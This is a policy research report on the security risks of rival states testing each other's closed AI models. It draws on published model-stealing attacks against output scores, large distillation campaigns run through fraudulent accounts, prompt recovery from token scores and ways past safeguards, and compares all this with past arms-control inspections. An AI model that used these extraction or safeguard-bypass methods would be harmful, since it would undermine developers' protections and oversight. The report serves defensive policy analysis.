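| Questioning the model | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low |
| Reading its internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High |
| Modifying its internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

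Stolen logins are a medium risk for nearly every type of access and a high risk for access to computing infrastructure. Lingering access is a high risk wherever testers can modify the model, its connected tools or the machines it runs on.

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to modify a model is the riskiest type of access, and that questioning it and seeing its test results are the least risky. But their ratings for access to system settings are lower still, with none above medium. The ratings are also easy to misread as a measure of how effective attacks are. For bypassing safeguards, questioning is rated riskier than reading the model's internals, although Casper and colleagues describe attacks that use internals as more powerful. Questioning probably rates higher because most people who get past a model's safeguards do so by writing prompts.

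Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks. This is in some tension with the taskforce's ratings, because AL2 includes fine-tuning, which falls in the taskforce's riskiest row. But that row also covers full permission to rewrite a model's weights. Testers who fine-tune a separate copy through a restricted interface cannot tamper with the version the public uses, so the lower estimate seems fair for them.

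The ratings are best read as a structured summary of opinion. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical, partly because developers disclose few incidents. Many of their real examples did not involve outside testing. Google supported the project, and staff from frontier developers took part. Developers have an interest in presenting access as dangerous, although the taskforce's stated aim was to make more access possible. The taskforce's biggest limitation here is that it considered only closed models and only testers from private companies or independent research, not government testers.

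### When the tester is the adversary

The taskforce considered state-backed attackers, but its safeguards assume that the tester is legitimate. In a reciprocal test, the tester could itself be a hostile intelligence service. The table below applies the taskforce's definitions to that case for two types of access. The ratings for a hostile service are the author's inference, not the taskforce's findings, and assume that the service is testing a helpful-only version.

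| Risk | Questioning: taskforce | Questioning: hostile service (inferred) | Reading internals: taskforce | Reading internals: hostile service (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Reconstruction | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Safety bypass | High | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | Not applicable |

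The risk of theft by questioning stays at medium because the service can already question the public version through ordinary accounts, and a test adds only a limited number of logged questions. Reconstruction becomes easier because the service can combine what its testers learn with stolen documents and information from employees it has recruited, then pass everything to its country's developers.

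The risk of weaponisation through questioning rises to high because the helpful-only version answers requests that the public version refuses. Reading the model's internals would also help the service design ways past the public version's safeguards. A hostile tester would keep such a weakness for later use instead of reporting it to the developer, as an honest tester would. Credential theft no longer applies because the service has its own login, and accidental exposure matters less when the tester already intends to take the information home.

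This is close to a worst case. If the service can already run an equally capable model without safeguards, the test gives it little new help with an attack. A service caught abusing its access would also risk its own side's access to the rival's models. That risk is a weaker deterrent when the rival's best models are open, because the service could keep testing them anyway.

Contracts would fail against such a tester for the same reasons as non-disclosure agreements. Hurel and colleagues list terms that require testers to destroy data, not to log answers for distillation, and to report any dangerous ability they discover, but a developer could not enforce any of these on a foreign intelligence service. Casper and colleagues consider only ordinary professional auditors, and even then they doubt that developers can enforce confidentiality as well with visiting auditors as with their own employees,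 unless outside law supports it.

Vetting would not help much either. Background checks are designed to catch people with divided loyalties, and a rival's testers could be entirely loyal to the rival. The state being tested could turn away known intelligence officers, but the rival would choose their replacements and could send engineers from its own AI companies. Those engineers would remember what they saw, and searching them as they left would not prevent that.

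The safeguards most likely to hold are those the tested state operates by itself. The taskforce lists the developer as solely responsible for every technical safeguard, but the contractual ones all depend on both sides. Logins that expire automatically and interfaces that accept only certain kinds of request work without the tester's goodwill. The list has no separate entry for model manipulation, although it is one of the main dangers of modifying a model. An obvious precaution is to let testers modify only a disposable copy.

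Casper and colleagues suggest ways to extend this protection to deeper tests. Besides working remotely, testers could develop their tests on a mock model and send them to the developer to run on the real one. Even if the weights stay on the developer's server, testers could reconstruct them from certain intermediate calculations. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process that lets developers object to particular requests and has an arbiter settle the dispute. Two rival states would first have to agree on the arbiter.

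These protections also create a problem for the testing state, because a tested state that controls the servers can secretly substitute a weaker model or watch the tests as they run. Brundage and colleagues want a testing environment that keeps the developer's secrets from the auditor and stops the developer from observing or influencing the tests.

### What rivals could safely develop together

Bucknall and colleagues think rivals might find it easier to cooperate on protocols and methods for verifying a deal than on evaluations or shared infrastructure. For each of these four areas, they asked whether cooperation could advance dangerous abilities worldwide, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or create an opportunity for sabotage. They based the ranking on their own reading of the technical issues, not on a survey or experiment, and they don't rule out cooperation in the harder areas.

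Protocols are less risky to share because they mostly contain what both sides already know. The United States shared safety technology on similar grounds in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Infrastructure is riskier to share because the computers and software that support safety research can also help build more capable models.

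Experts rate joint research on verification methods favourably because many of these methods only confirm a claim that a state has already made, such as how much computing it used for a training run. Evaluations, by contrast, uncover new facts about a model. A red-line test does both, because checking a state's claim that its model cannot help with a biological weapon requires the other state to explore what the model can do. The favourable rating therefore does not show that testing a rival's model is safe.

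Even in joint research, a partner might hide a flaw in a verification method and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these methods in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Rivals could develop testing software the same way. The British institute's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are general platforms for running tests, and Bucknall and colleagues think sharing such tools is unlikely to expose sensitive information. Two rivals could agree on a platform like these and examine its code before either gave the other access to a model.

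## Experiments and recorded cases of what a model's answers give away

The RUSI taskforce counted two different things as model theft: copying a model's weights and training another model on its answers. It rated the two together as a medium risk when a tester can only ask questions. There is now better evidence on both than these ratings. Computer scientists have measured how much of a network they can reconstruct from outside, and American companies and agencies have published figures on rivals who trained their own models on answers from American models.

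### What output scores reveal

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. GPT-4's vocabulary has roughly 100,000 tokens. A model computes the scores from a much shorter list of numbers called the *hidden vector*, which had between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers in Meta's LLaMA models of 2023. The last layer of the network is the table of weights used to turn the hidden vector into scores.

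Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that the scores give away the length of the short list. For a single prompt, the scores are

z = Wh

where *h* is the hidden vector, with *d* numbers in it, and *W* is the last layer, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and *d* columns. The scores from many prompts, set side by side, form a table *Q* = *WH*, where *H* holds all the hidden vectors. The *rank* of *Q* is the number of its columns that are not just combinations of the others, and it cannot exceed *d* however many prompts one adds. With Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the rank rose with each new prompt until it reached about 2,048 and then stopped. The model's hidden vector has 2,048 numbers.

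The same table also reveals the last layer, *W*, multiplied by an unknown *d*-by-*d* table. Carlini and colleagues proved that, for the usual kind of network, the scores can never determine *W* exactly.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack run, with OpenAI's permission, on five of its commercial models. The researchers found hidden sizes of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, and extracted the whole last layer of ada and babbage for less than $20. They also found the hidden sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800 in queries. OpenAI confirmed both sizes and asked the researchers not to publish them.

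This was the first time anyone had extracted precise information of this kind from a commercial language model, but the last layer is a very small part of the model. In the largest LLaMA model of that period, it holds about one in 250 of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers beneath it and no immediate practical use for the last layer itself.

The method relied on an interface that let customers raise or lower the chance of particular tokens, and most versions also needed one that displayed token probabilities. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, and according to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), the major models no longer accept the queries the method needed.

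Researchers have since found an expensive way around the restrictions. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the dimensions of 32 open models using only the probability of each token the model wrote and the timing of its replies. Their estimates of hidden size were off by 23% on average, and four were exactly right. For models with more than three billion weights, their estimates of the number of layers and the total size were off by roughly half.

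A usable estimate took between 100 billion and a trillion tokens. A test that collected a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would yield only one billion, so it would have to be 100 to 1,000 times as long. Ellis and colleagues also ran the models themselves, and none had more than 30 billion weights. The method might do better or worse against a frontier model on a company's servers.

A rival can estimate a model's size roughly, and much more cheaply, from plain text. The method in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) relies on the fact that a model cannot deduce the year an obscure museum opened. It has to store such facts, and storing them takes weights. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity and calibrated them on 93 open models of known size. The estimate is coarse, likely falling between about a third of the true size and three times it.

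A tester could fit 1,400 questions into almost any test. This hardly matters for a model already on sale, because analysts can make a similar estimate from its price and speed. An unreleased model has no price, so the rival would learn something new from the questions. Li also compares the mistakes that models make, since two models that give the same wrong answers about obscure facts probably share weights or training. A rival could use such a comparison to judge, without seeing any internals, whether a new model came from a fresh training run or was a refinement of an old one.

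### Why honest answers do not carry out the weights

A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. One million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at about 4 bytes a token, take up 4 gigabytes. So even if every byte of every answer described the weights, the testers would get 0.4% of the model.

The answers a model would normally give do not carry pieces of its weights. An answer about a virus consists mostly of ordinary language and known virology, and countless different sets of weights could have produced it. A corrupt engineer could in principle make the server hide pieces of the weights in its replies. The limit on the volume of answers would then be the real protection, because the server would have to send about 250 million such answers to leak the whole model.

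The volume of text alone doesn't guarantee that the weights are safe. The largest distillation campaign described below involved 151 million exchanges. At the same length and size per answer, that is about 600 gigabytes of text, more than half the size of the model in this example. The weights are still protected in that case because nobody knows how to work them out from the text. Carlini and colleagues point out that the methods for copying a network almost exactly work only on small networks of a simpler design.

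Limited output volume does not protect the model if testers receive the full list of scores for every token, because those scores carry as much independent information as the hidden vector behind them. If the vector has 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, the scores for a billion tokens carry 16 terabytes of information, sixteen times the size of the model. The tested state's only protection would then be the lack of a method for getting past the last layer. Unlike the 0.4% figure, that could change with advances in mathematics.

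### Why distillation does not need the weights

Carlini and colleagues distinguish between a thief who wants a copy that behaves like the original on every input and one who wants a copy that performs as well on some range of tasks. Distillation is an attempt at the second. The rival already has a capable model of its own but lacks good solutions to hard problems, which the stronger model's answers contain.

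The amount of text can be very small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they took up some 20 megabytes, a few ten-thousandths of the size of the model they helped train. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

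Reuters reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. But it can pass on selected skills, and a state that tests its rival's model on one dangerous subject would collect answers on exactly that subject.

Developers have tried to make their models' answers less useful for training other models. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine such defences and found most of them ineffective even against unsophisticated copying. Rewording the answers gave no meaningful protection, presumably because the reworded answers still contained the solutions. Only removing the model's written reasoning weakened the copy's reasoning much, and even that did not harm the copy's other abilities.

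A tested state could not safely use these defences against a tester anyway. In a September advisory, American security agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their models' answers to customers they suspect of distillation. Doing that during an inspection would make the results unreliable, and a rival who discovered it would reasonably conclude that the state was cheating.

### The recorded campaigns

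According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through commercial resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' questions with those of ordinary customers.

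The developers targeted different capabilities. MiniMax, with over 13 million exchanges, concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek's campaign had just over 150,000 exchanges. Some of its prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to an answer. Others had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which gave DeepSeek a source of rewards for training its own model.

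Later reports gave larger numbers. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told American senators of nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese developers. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges. The article also describes developers buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which a company can hardly detect by watching its own accounts.

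American officials repeated the charge in a White House memo of 23 April, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI followed on 8 September 2026 with a joint advisory on the distillation of American models by Chinese developers. The agencies named six companies and said that distillation was the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that the American and British institutes tested in July.

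When American officials raised the matter at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation without telling companies to distil American models.

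Sources disagree about how much the campaigns achieved. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Even the White House acknowledged in its memo that the copies do not match the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

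The strongest claims come from parties with an interest in them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the same announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports. But it had access to the account records and says it traced some accounts to individual researchers, so its figures for the volume of traffic deserve more weight than its claims about what the traffic achieved. The advisory contains at least one mistake. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

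For a state deciding whether to admit testers, the dispute over how much of China's progress comes from distillation matters more for models that the rival cannot yet access than for those it can. Chinese developers already collect far more answers from accessible models than a test would give them. If distillation explains most of their progress, all of those answers are valuable, but the test's share of the total is the same whichever side is right.

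### A test's queries compared with a campaign's

No rival state has done such an inspection, so the number of queries has to be assumed. If the testers worded each of 500 questions ten ways and asked each version 100 times, they would collect 500,000 answers.

| Queries | Number of exchanges | Compared with the 500,000-answer test |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Google's Gemini | 100,000 | One fifth |
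| DeepSeek's campaign against Claude | Over 150,000 | About one third |
| Moonshot's campaign against Claude | Over 3.4 million | 7 times |
| MiniMax's campaign against Claude | Over 13 million | 26 times |
| Alibaba's campaign, as told to senators | Nearly 29 million | 58 times |
| Alibaba operation in the September report | 151 million | 302 times |

The Gemini figure is Google's own, quoted by Lawfare. The two Alibaba figures may overlap. Exchanges also vary in length, and one step in a long programming task can be much longer than a short answer about biology.

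The figures in the table suggest that a test can be large enough to matter. DeepSeek evidently thought 150,000 exchanges were worth collecting, and this test is more than three times that size. A more thorough test would be larger still. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt only once in a thousand attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Running the same 5,000 prompts with 3,000 attempts at each would produce 15 million answers, slightly more than MiniMax collected.

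But the answers would be much less useful than MiniMax's. Training a model requires many different problems, and 15 million replies to 5,000 prompts on pathogens would be very repetitive. The states could agree in advance on which subjects the questions may cover. This would limit the test's training value more effectively than a cap on queries, without making the test less thorough. The tested model's developer could check the questions against that agreement as they arrived.

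For a model already on sale, the test adds little to what the rival can get. Half a million answers are about 0.3% of the exchanges in the largest Alibaba operation. The campaigns questioned the same public models, on subjects the developers chose and without the tested state's supervision. If the model's weights are public, the rival can generate as many answers as it likes at home, so a test gives it none it could not already get.

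This argument depends on the rival still being able to get answers through distillation campaigns. Anthropic says it has built systems to detect distillation and tightened its checks on new accounts. If American developers managed to shut the campaigns down, a supervised test could become one of the rival's few sources of answers, and so a greater security risk. They still have some way to go. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop but that purchases of other people's conversations are harder to prevent.

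### What a test can add

A state has more to lose when the test gives its rival something that no customer can buy.

The clearest example is an unreleased model. No reseller can supply its answers, so a test held two months before release gives the rival a two-month start on distilling it. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day of release suggests that developers care about even a short delay. The tested state could schedule the test close to the release date, or keep the transcripts on its own premises until the model is on sale. Neither measure would help with models that a developer uses internally and never intends to sell, which a red line on dangerous abilities may well have to cover.

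The helpful-only version also gives the rival new answers, at least on subjects that the public version refuses to discuss. On most other subjects the two versions presumably give similar answers, so this advantage is limited to the dangerous subjects, which are the ones the test is about. It matters most for a red line on hacking, because a rival state might well want thousands of worked examples of breaking into computer networks. Reuters found that Chinese military researchers had already trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models, as AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports.

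Raw reasoning is a harder case because it is useful to both testers and competitors. Companies have mostly stopped showing it to customers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes how developers hide it or replace it with short summaries, and finds that a student model can still gain some ability from the summaries. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports substantial improvement in student models trained only on answers and, where available, summaries.

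A rival may gain less from seeing a model's raw reasoning than developers fear. The best evidence comes from *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Earlier studies usually measured the student model straight after distillation. This study then trained the student further with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for good answers. After this training, data that anyone could get from current interfaces improved the student's reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning did. A national laboratory would certainly continue training, so this comparison is more realistic.

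The distillers' behaviour suggests that raw reasoning still has some value. Late in its campaign, Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and the largest Alibaba operation also targeted it. They may have wanted to save computing power, which Chinese developers are short of, or they may not have known that answers would be enough. On this evidence, showing testers the reasoning does add risk, but probably not much, and a tested state could reduce it by letting testers read the reasoning on a supervised screen without taking copies.

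Finally, a test might give the rival state output scores that customers no longer get. OpenAI and Google have restricted the features that exposed a model's hidden size and last layer, and a treaty that gave testers unrestricted scores would expose them again. The scores could also expose text. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) deals with using output scores to discover a hidden prompt, which in a test might contain the developer's instructions for handling dangerous requests.

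Testers need only the scores for the few tokens of the answer they are checking, far fewer than a thief needs. For each prompt, the attack by Carlini and colleagues needs at least as many scores as there are numbers in the hidden vector, which is thousands. One defence they suggest is to cap the scores well below that number, and a red-line test could work comfortably within such a cap. Providing scores might reduce the total leakage, because a few of them can replace the 3,000 attempts that a rare answer would otherwise require.

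The tested state should not rely too heavily on any one of these restrictions. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of models sold as services and found that researchers had tested defences on real commercial services at less than half the rate at which they had tested attacks.

### Using the model during the test

The costs so far come from what the rival can learn about the model or teach its own. The rival can also use the model while it has access, and this cost doesn't depend on the number of answers in the same way. A thousand answers are of little use for training, but one of them might contain a working method of breaking into a widely used operating system.

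In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. A rival invited to test the model that month would have had temporary use of a model that most of Anthropic's own customers could not get. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

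A test of hacking ability is also hard to tell apart from hacking. The testers give the model a piece of software and ask it to break in. If they secretly include the code of a real router or power-station controller, the model may find them a flaw that lets them into every machine that runs it. They can keep using that flaw after their access to the model ends, until somebody repairs it. Biology is different because a rival with a written protocol still has months of laboratory work to do.

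The tested state could insist on choosing the targets itself, but then the testers would have to worry that the developer had trained the model to fail on them. The two sides might avoid this problem by building artificial targets together and drawing a few at random on the day of the test, though real software would be a more convincing test.

The log helps more here than it does against distillation. A state that keeps a complete log of the test can read every flaw the model found and warn whoever maintains the software. So a rival that used the test to look for a way into a foreign power grid would show its intended victim both the target and the method. The rival could still gain by attacking before anyone read the log, which is a reason to review it daily instead of at the end of the test.

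The advantage from this kind of access also shrinks as similar models reach the market. In June 2026, about two months after it restricted Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so a tester with the safeguards switched off would still have had access to capabilities that the public did not.

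## What weapons inspections gave away and how states limited it

No state is publicly known to have let a rival test a closed AI model, so the closest evidence on the security risks of such access comes from weapons inspections. From the 1960s until 2026, Washington and Moscow bargained over what each other's inspectors could see, down to the number of cables in a hole and the storage of X-ray tapes. This evidence has a large gap because governments publish what they agreed to show but rarely disclose what else their own inspectors learned.

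### The test-ban talks of 1963

In 1963, seismologists could not always tell the tremors of an underground nuclear explosion from those of an earthquake. Under a ban on all nuclear tests, inspectors would have had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and each visit would also have given them a chance to spy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three visits a year and the United States asked for seven, but Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist.

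The treaty signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* attributes the exception partly to the failure to agree on how many inspections to allow. No inspections took place, so no secrets leaked, but both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

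A deal on AI could easily end the same way, with two states agreeing to limit what they can observe from outside, such as large data centres, but not what the models can do.

### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. By early 1988 neither had ratified the treaty, because they disagreed about how to measure explosions on each other's territory. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) compared the available methods. In the table, an uncertainty of a factor of 2 means that 95 times out of 100, the estimate for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

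| Method | Place of measurement | Uncertainty for large Soviet tests | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, as Washington used it | Outside the country | Factor of 2 | Little |
| Best seismic methods of 1988 | Outside the country | Factor of 1.5 to 1.6 | Little |
| Best seismic methods, after calibrating the test site | Outside the country | Factor of 1.3 | Little, once calibration is over |
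| Shock-wave cable | Metres from the bomb | Factor of 1.3 (US State Department estimate) | Test preparations, the bomb's container, electrical signals from the explosion |
| Chemical analysis of radioactive debris | At the test site | Benchmark for the cable method | The bomb's design and performance |

The Reagan administration wanted to measure underground nuclear explosions with a cable. Engineers lower it into a hole near the bomb and send electrical pulses along it. The shock wave shortens the cable as it spreads through the rock, so the pulses return sooner. Engineers use the return times to calculate the speed of the shock wave, and from that they estimate the size of the explosion.

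The cable also tends to pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, and Lamb warned that analyzing this pulse in detail would reveal sensitive information about the bomb. Foreign staff would have to spend about ten weeks at the test site, where they could watch the preparations and examine the outside of the bomb's container. The main protection was to design recording equipment that did not capture the sensitive signals. A list of records at the US National Archives includes the design of an "anti-intrusive device" for this purpose.

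In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two states tried out the methods on each other. Each exploded one of its own bombs at its own test site while the other's scientists measured the explosion, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan on 14 September. The agreement on how to do this ran to 105 pages. The Soviets had first suggested that each side supply the bomb for the other's site, so that it would know the design of the bomb it was measuring and could check its instruments against it. Instead, the two sides agreed to treat the reading from a cable in the bomb's hole as the true yield.

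On the day of the second explosion, the White House said that the cable method was effective and unintrusive and that Moscow should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The White House had promoted the method for five years, so it was not a neutral judge. But the two states wrote the method into a new protocol, and the treaty came into force in December 1990.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the experiment with making ratification possible. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* agrees but also calls the experiment a product of improved US-Soviet relations under Mikhail Gorbachev, so those relations may explain both the experiment and the ratification. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought meeting American physicists had mattered more than the procedures.

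The 1990 protocol, reproduced in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1974), generally let visiting scientists use sensing cables only on tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons, with no more than six cables in a hole. They had to describe their recording format and computer program in advance so that the hosts could read any digital data. Before leaving, they also had to give the hosts a copy of their measurements of the holes and the surrounding rock.

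Other scientists had been preparing for a complete ban since the 1970s. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body attached to the disarmament talks in Geneva, spent two decades developing and testing ideas for a monitoring system. Negotiators later used those ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 10 September 1996, according to the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022).

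Daley takes the group's work as evidence that joint technical testing can come before political agreement. He cautions that the group relied on existing arms-control institutions and that 20 years is too long to wait for AI. The group also had an easier task, because its members could practise on earthquakes, which are not secret. Good technical preparation did not resolve the political disagreements, since the treaty has never entered into force.

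### Inspectors at the factory gate

The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. It also let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, day and night, for up to 13 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, and the Soviets went to Magna, Utah. The inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter but could not enter the plants.

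The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile that was one of the Soviet Union's most modern. The two had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars. Their second stages differed in length, measuring 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. The Americans needed to know which missile was in the canister, and the Soviets did not want them to learn much more than that about the SS-25.

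The treaty let the inspectors weigh and measure any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, and image the missile inside to find its length and diameter. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor that would show whether a missile was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The inspectors could also choose eight canisters a year to be opened. American negotiators knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations, but judged these checks sufficient.

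The sensor was an X-ray machine called CargoScan. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, equipment and operating procedures, and it was still not running 20 months after the treaty came into force. In February 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials raised new concerns about the storage of the magnetic tapes, the operating procedures and X-ray safety. They may have worried about the tapes because analysts in Washington could study a stored image for years.

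On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The Americans measured the missile by hand and asked to X-ray it, but the Soviets refused. The Americans watched the railcar constantly and had the missile's canister opened, as the treaty allowed. On 9 March plant officials took the railcar away without a scan. Two more missiles left without scans that day, and the US Secretary of State, James Baker, formally protested.

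Experts from both capitals then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that addressed the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could do under the treaty. The machine was running by the end of the month. Lifflander (2015), writing in the *Moscow Times*, calls the dispute a rare low point in the treaty's operation. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that resolving such disputes often depends more on politics than on technology, and that technical solutions work best when both sides want to avoid a political fight, as seems to have been the case at Votkinsk.

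The Soviet inspectors in Utah had much less to see. The Magna plant had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987, and the United States opened it to them for the sake of reciprocity.

### Missile data under START and New START

During a flight test, a missile broadcasts measurements known as telemetry. The other side can use them to estimate the missile's launch weight, its engine burn time and the number of warheads it can release. The SALT II treaty of 1979 banned withholding telemetry needed for verification, but let the testing state decide which data was needed. The START treaty of 1991 instead banned encryption on almost all flight tests and required each side to hand over its telemetry tapes.

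Each side also had 65 days after a test to explain how to read the data, according to protocol text published by the Federation of American Scientists. The explanation did not have to cover data broadcast by the re-entry vehicle, which carries the warhead.

START also let inspectors check the number of warheads on up to ten missiles a year, chosen at short notice. The host could cover the front of the missile, as long as inspectors could still see that it carried no more warheads than declared. The inspectors learned nothing about its structure or electronics.

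These rules limited what inspectors learned, but inspectors still learned about more than compliance. The Congressional Research Service reports that they gathered useful information about weapons, facilities and procedures not directly connected to the treaty's limits. It adds that the telemetry gave each side a better understanding of the other's missiles, which may have prevented exaggerated fears. Both governments wanted to keep parts of the system when START was about to expire, so they evidently found this much exposure acceptable.

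New START, which came into force in 2011, required much less disclosure. Russia objected to sharing telemetry because it was developing new missiles, while the United States was only testing old ones occasionally. The two sides agreed to share telemetry from an equal number of launches, up to five a year. An annex published by the US Department of Defense ruled out exchanging data from re-entry vehicles. For 2012, each side shared data on one launch, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange*. The US Defense Secretary said Washington did not need the data to verify the treaty, which, unlike its predecessor, did not limit the weight a missile could carry. American monitoring at Votkinsk had already ended in December 2009.

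Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022. It suspended its participation in the treaty in early 2023 and then stopped sending data and telemetry as well. The United States responded in kind. Vladimir Putin's main stated reason for the suspension was Western support for Ukraine, not anything inspectors had learned. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the State Department had detected no Russian breakout from the limits but, without inspections, could not confirm for three years that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the department judged Russia may have slightly exceeded that limit for part of 2024. The department based that judgement on satellites and other intelligence, so Washington could still monitor Russia's warheads without inspections,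 but with less certainty.

### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

Missile plants mainly made weapons, whereas private companies develop most frontier models and sell them for ordinary uses. Inspections of civilian industry, such as those under the Chemical Weapons Convention (in force since 1997), are a closer comparison in that respect. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes the convention's strongest tool, the *challenge inspection*. A member state that suspects another of a violation can request one at as little as 12 hours' notice, and the suspected state cannot refuse.

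Inspectors may therefore arrive at a factory full of trade secrets. The convention protects these through *managed access*, or inspection under negotiated limits. Its verification annex allows the host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host may let inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of showing them all. It may also restrict sample analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, which keeps the rest of the sample's composition secret. A host that limits access must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way.

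It is hard to say how effective managed access would be in a serious dispute, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The threat of an inspection may have deterred cheating, or governments may have been reluctant to request one.

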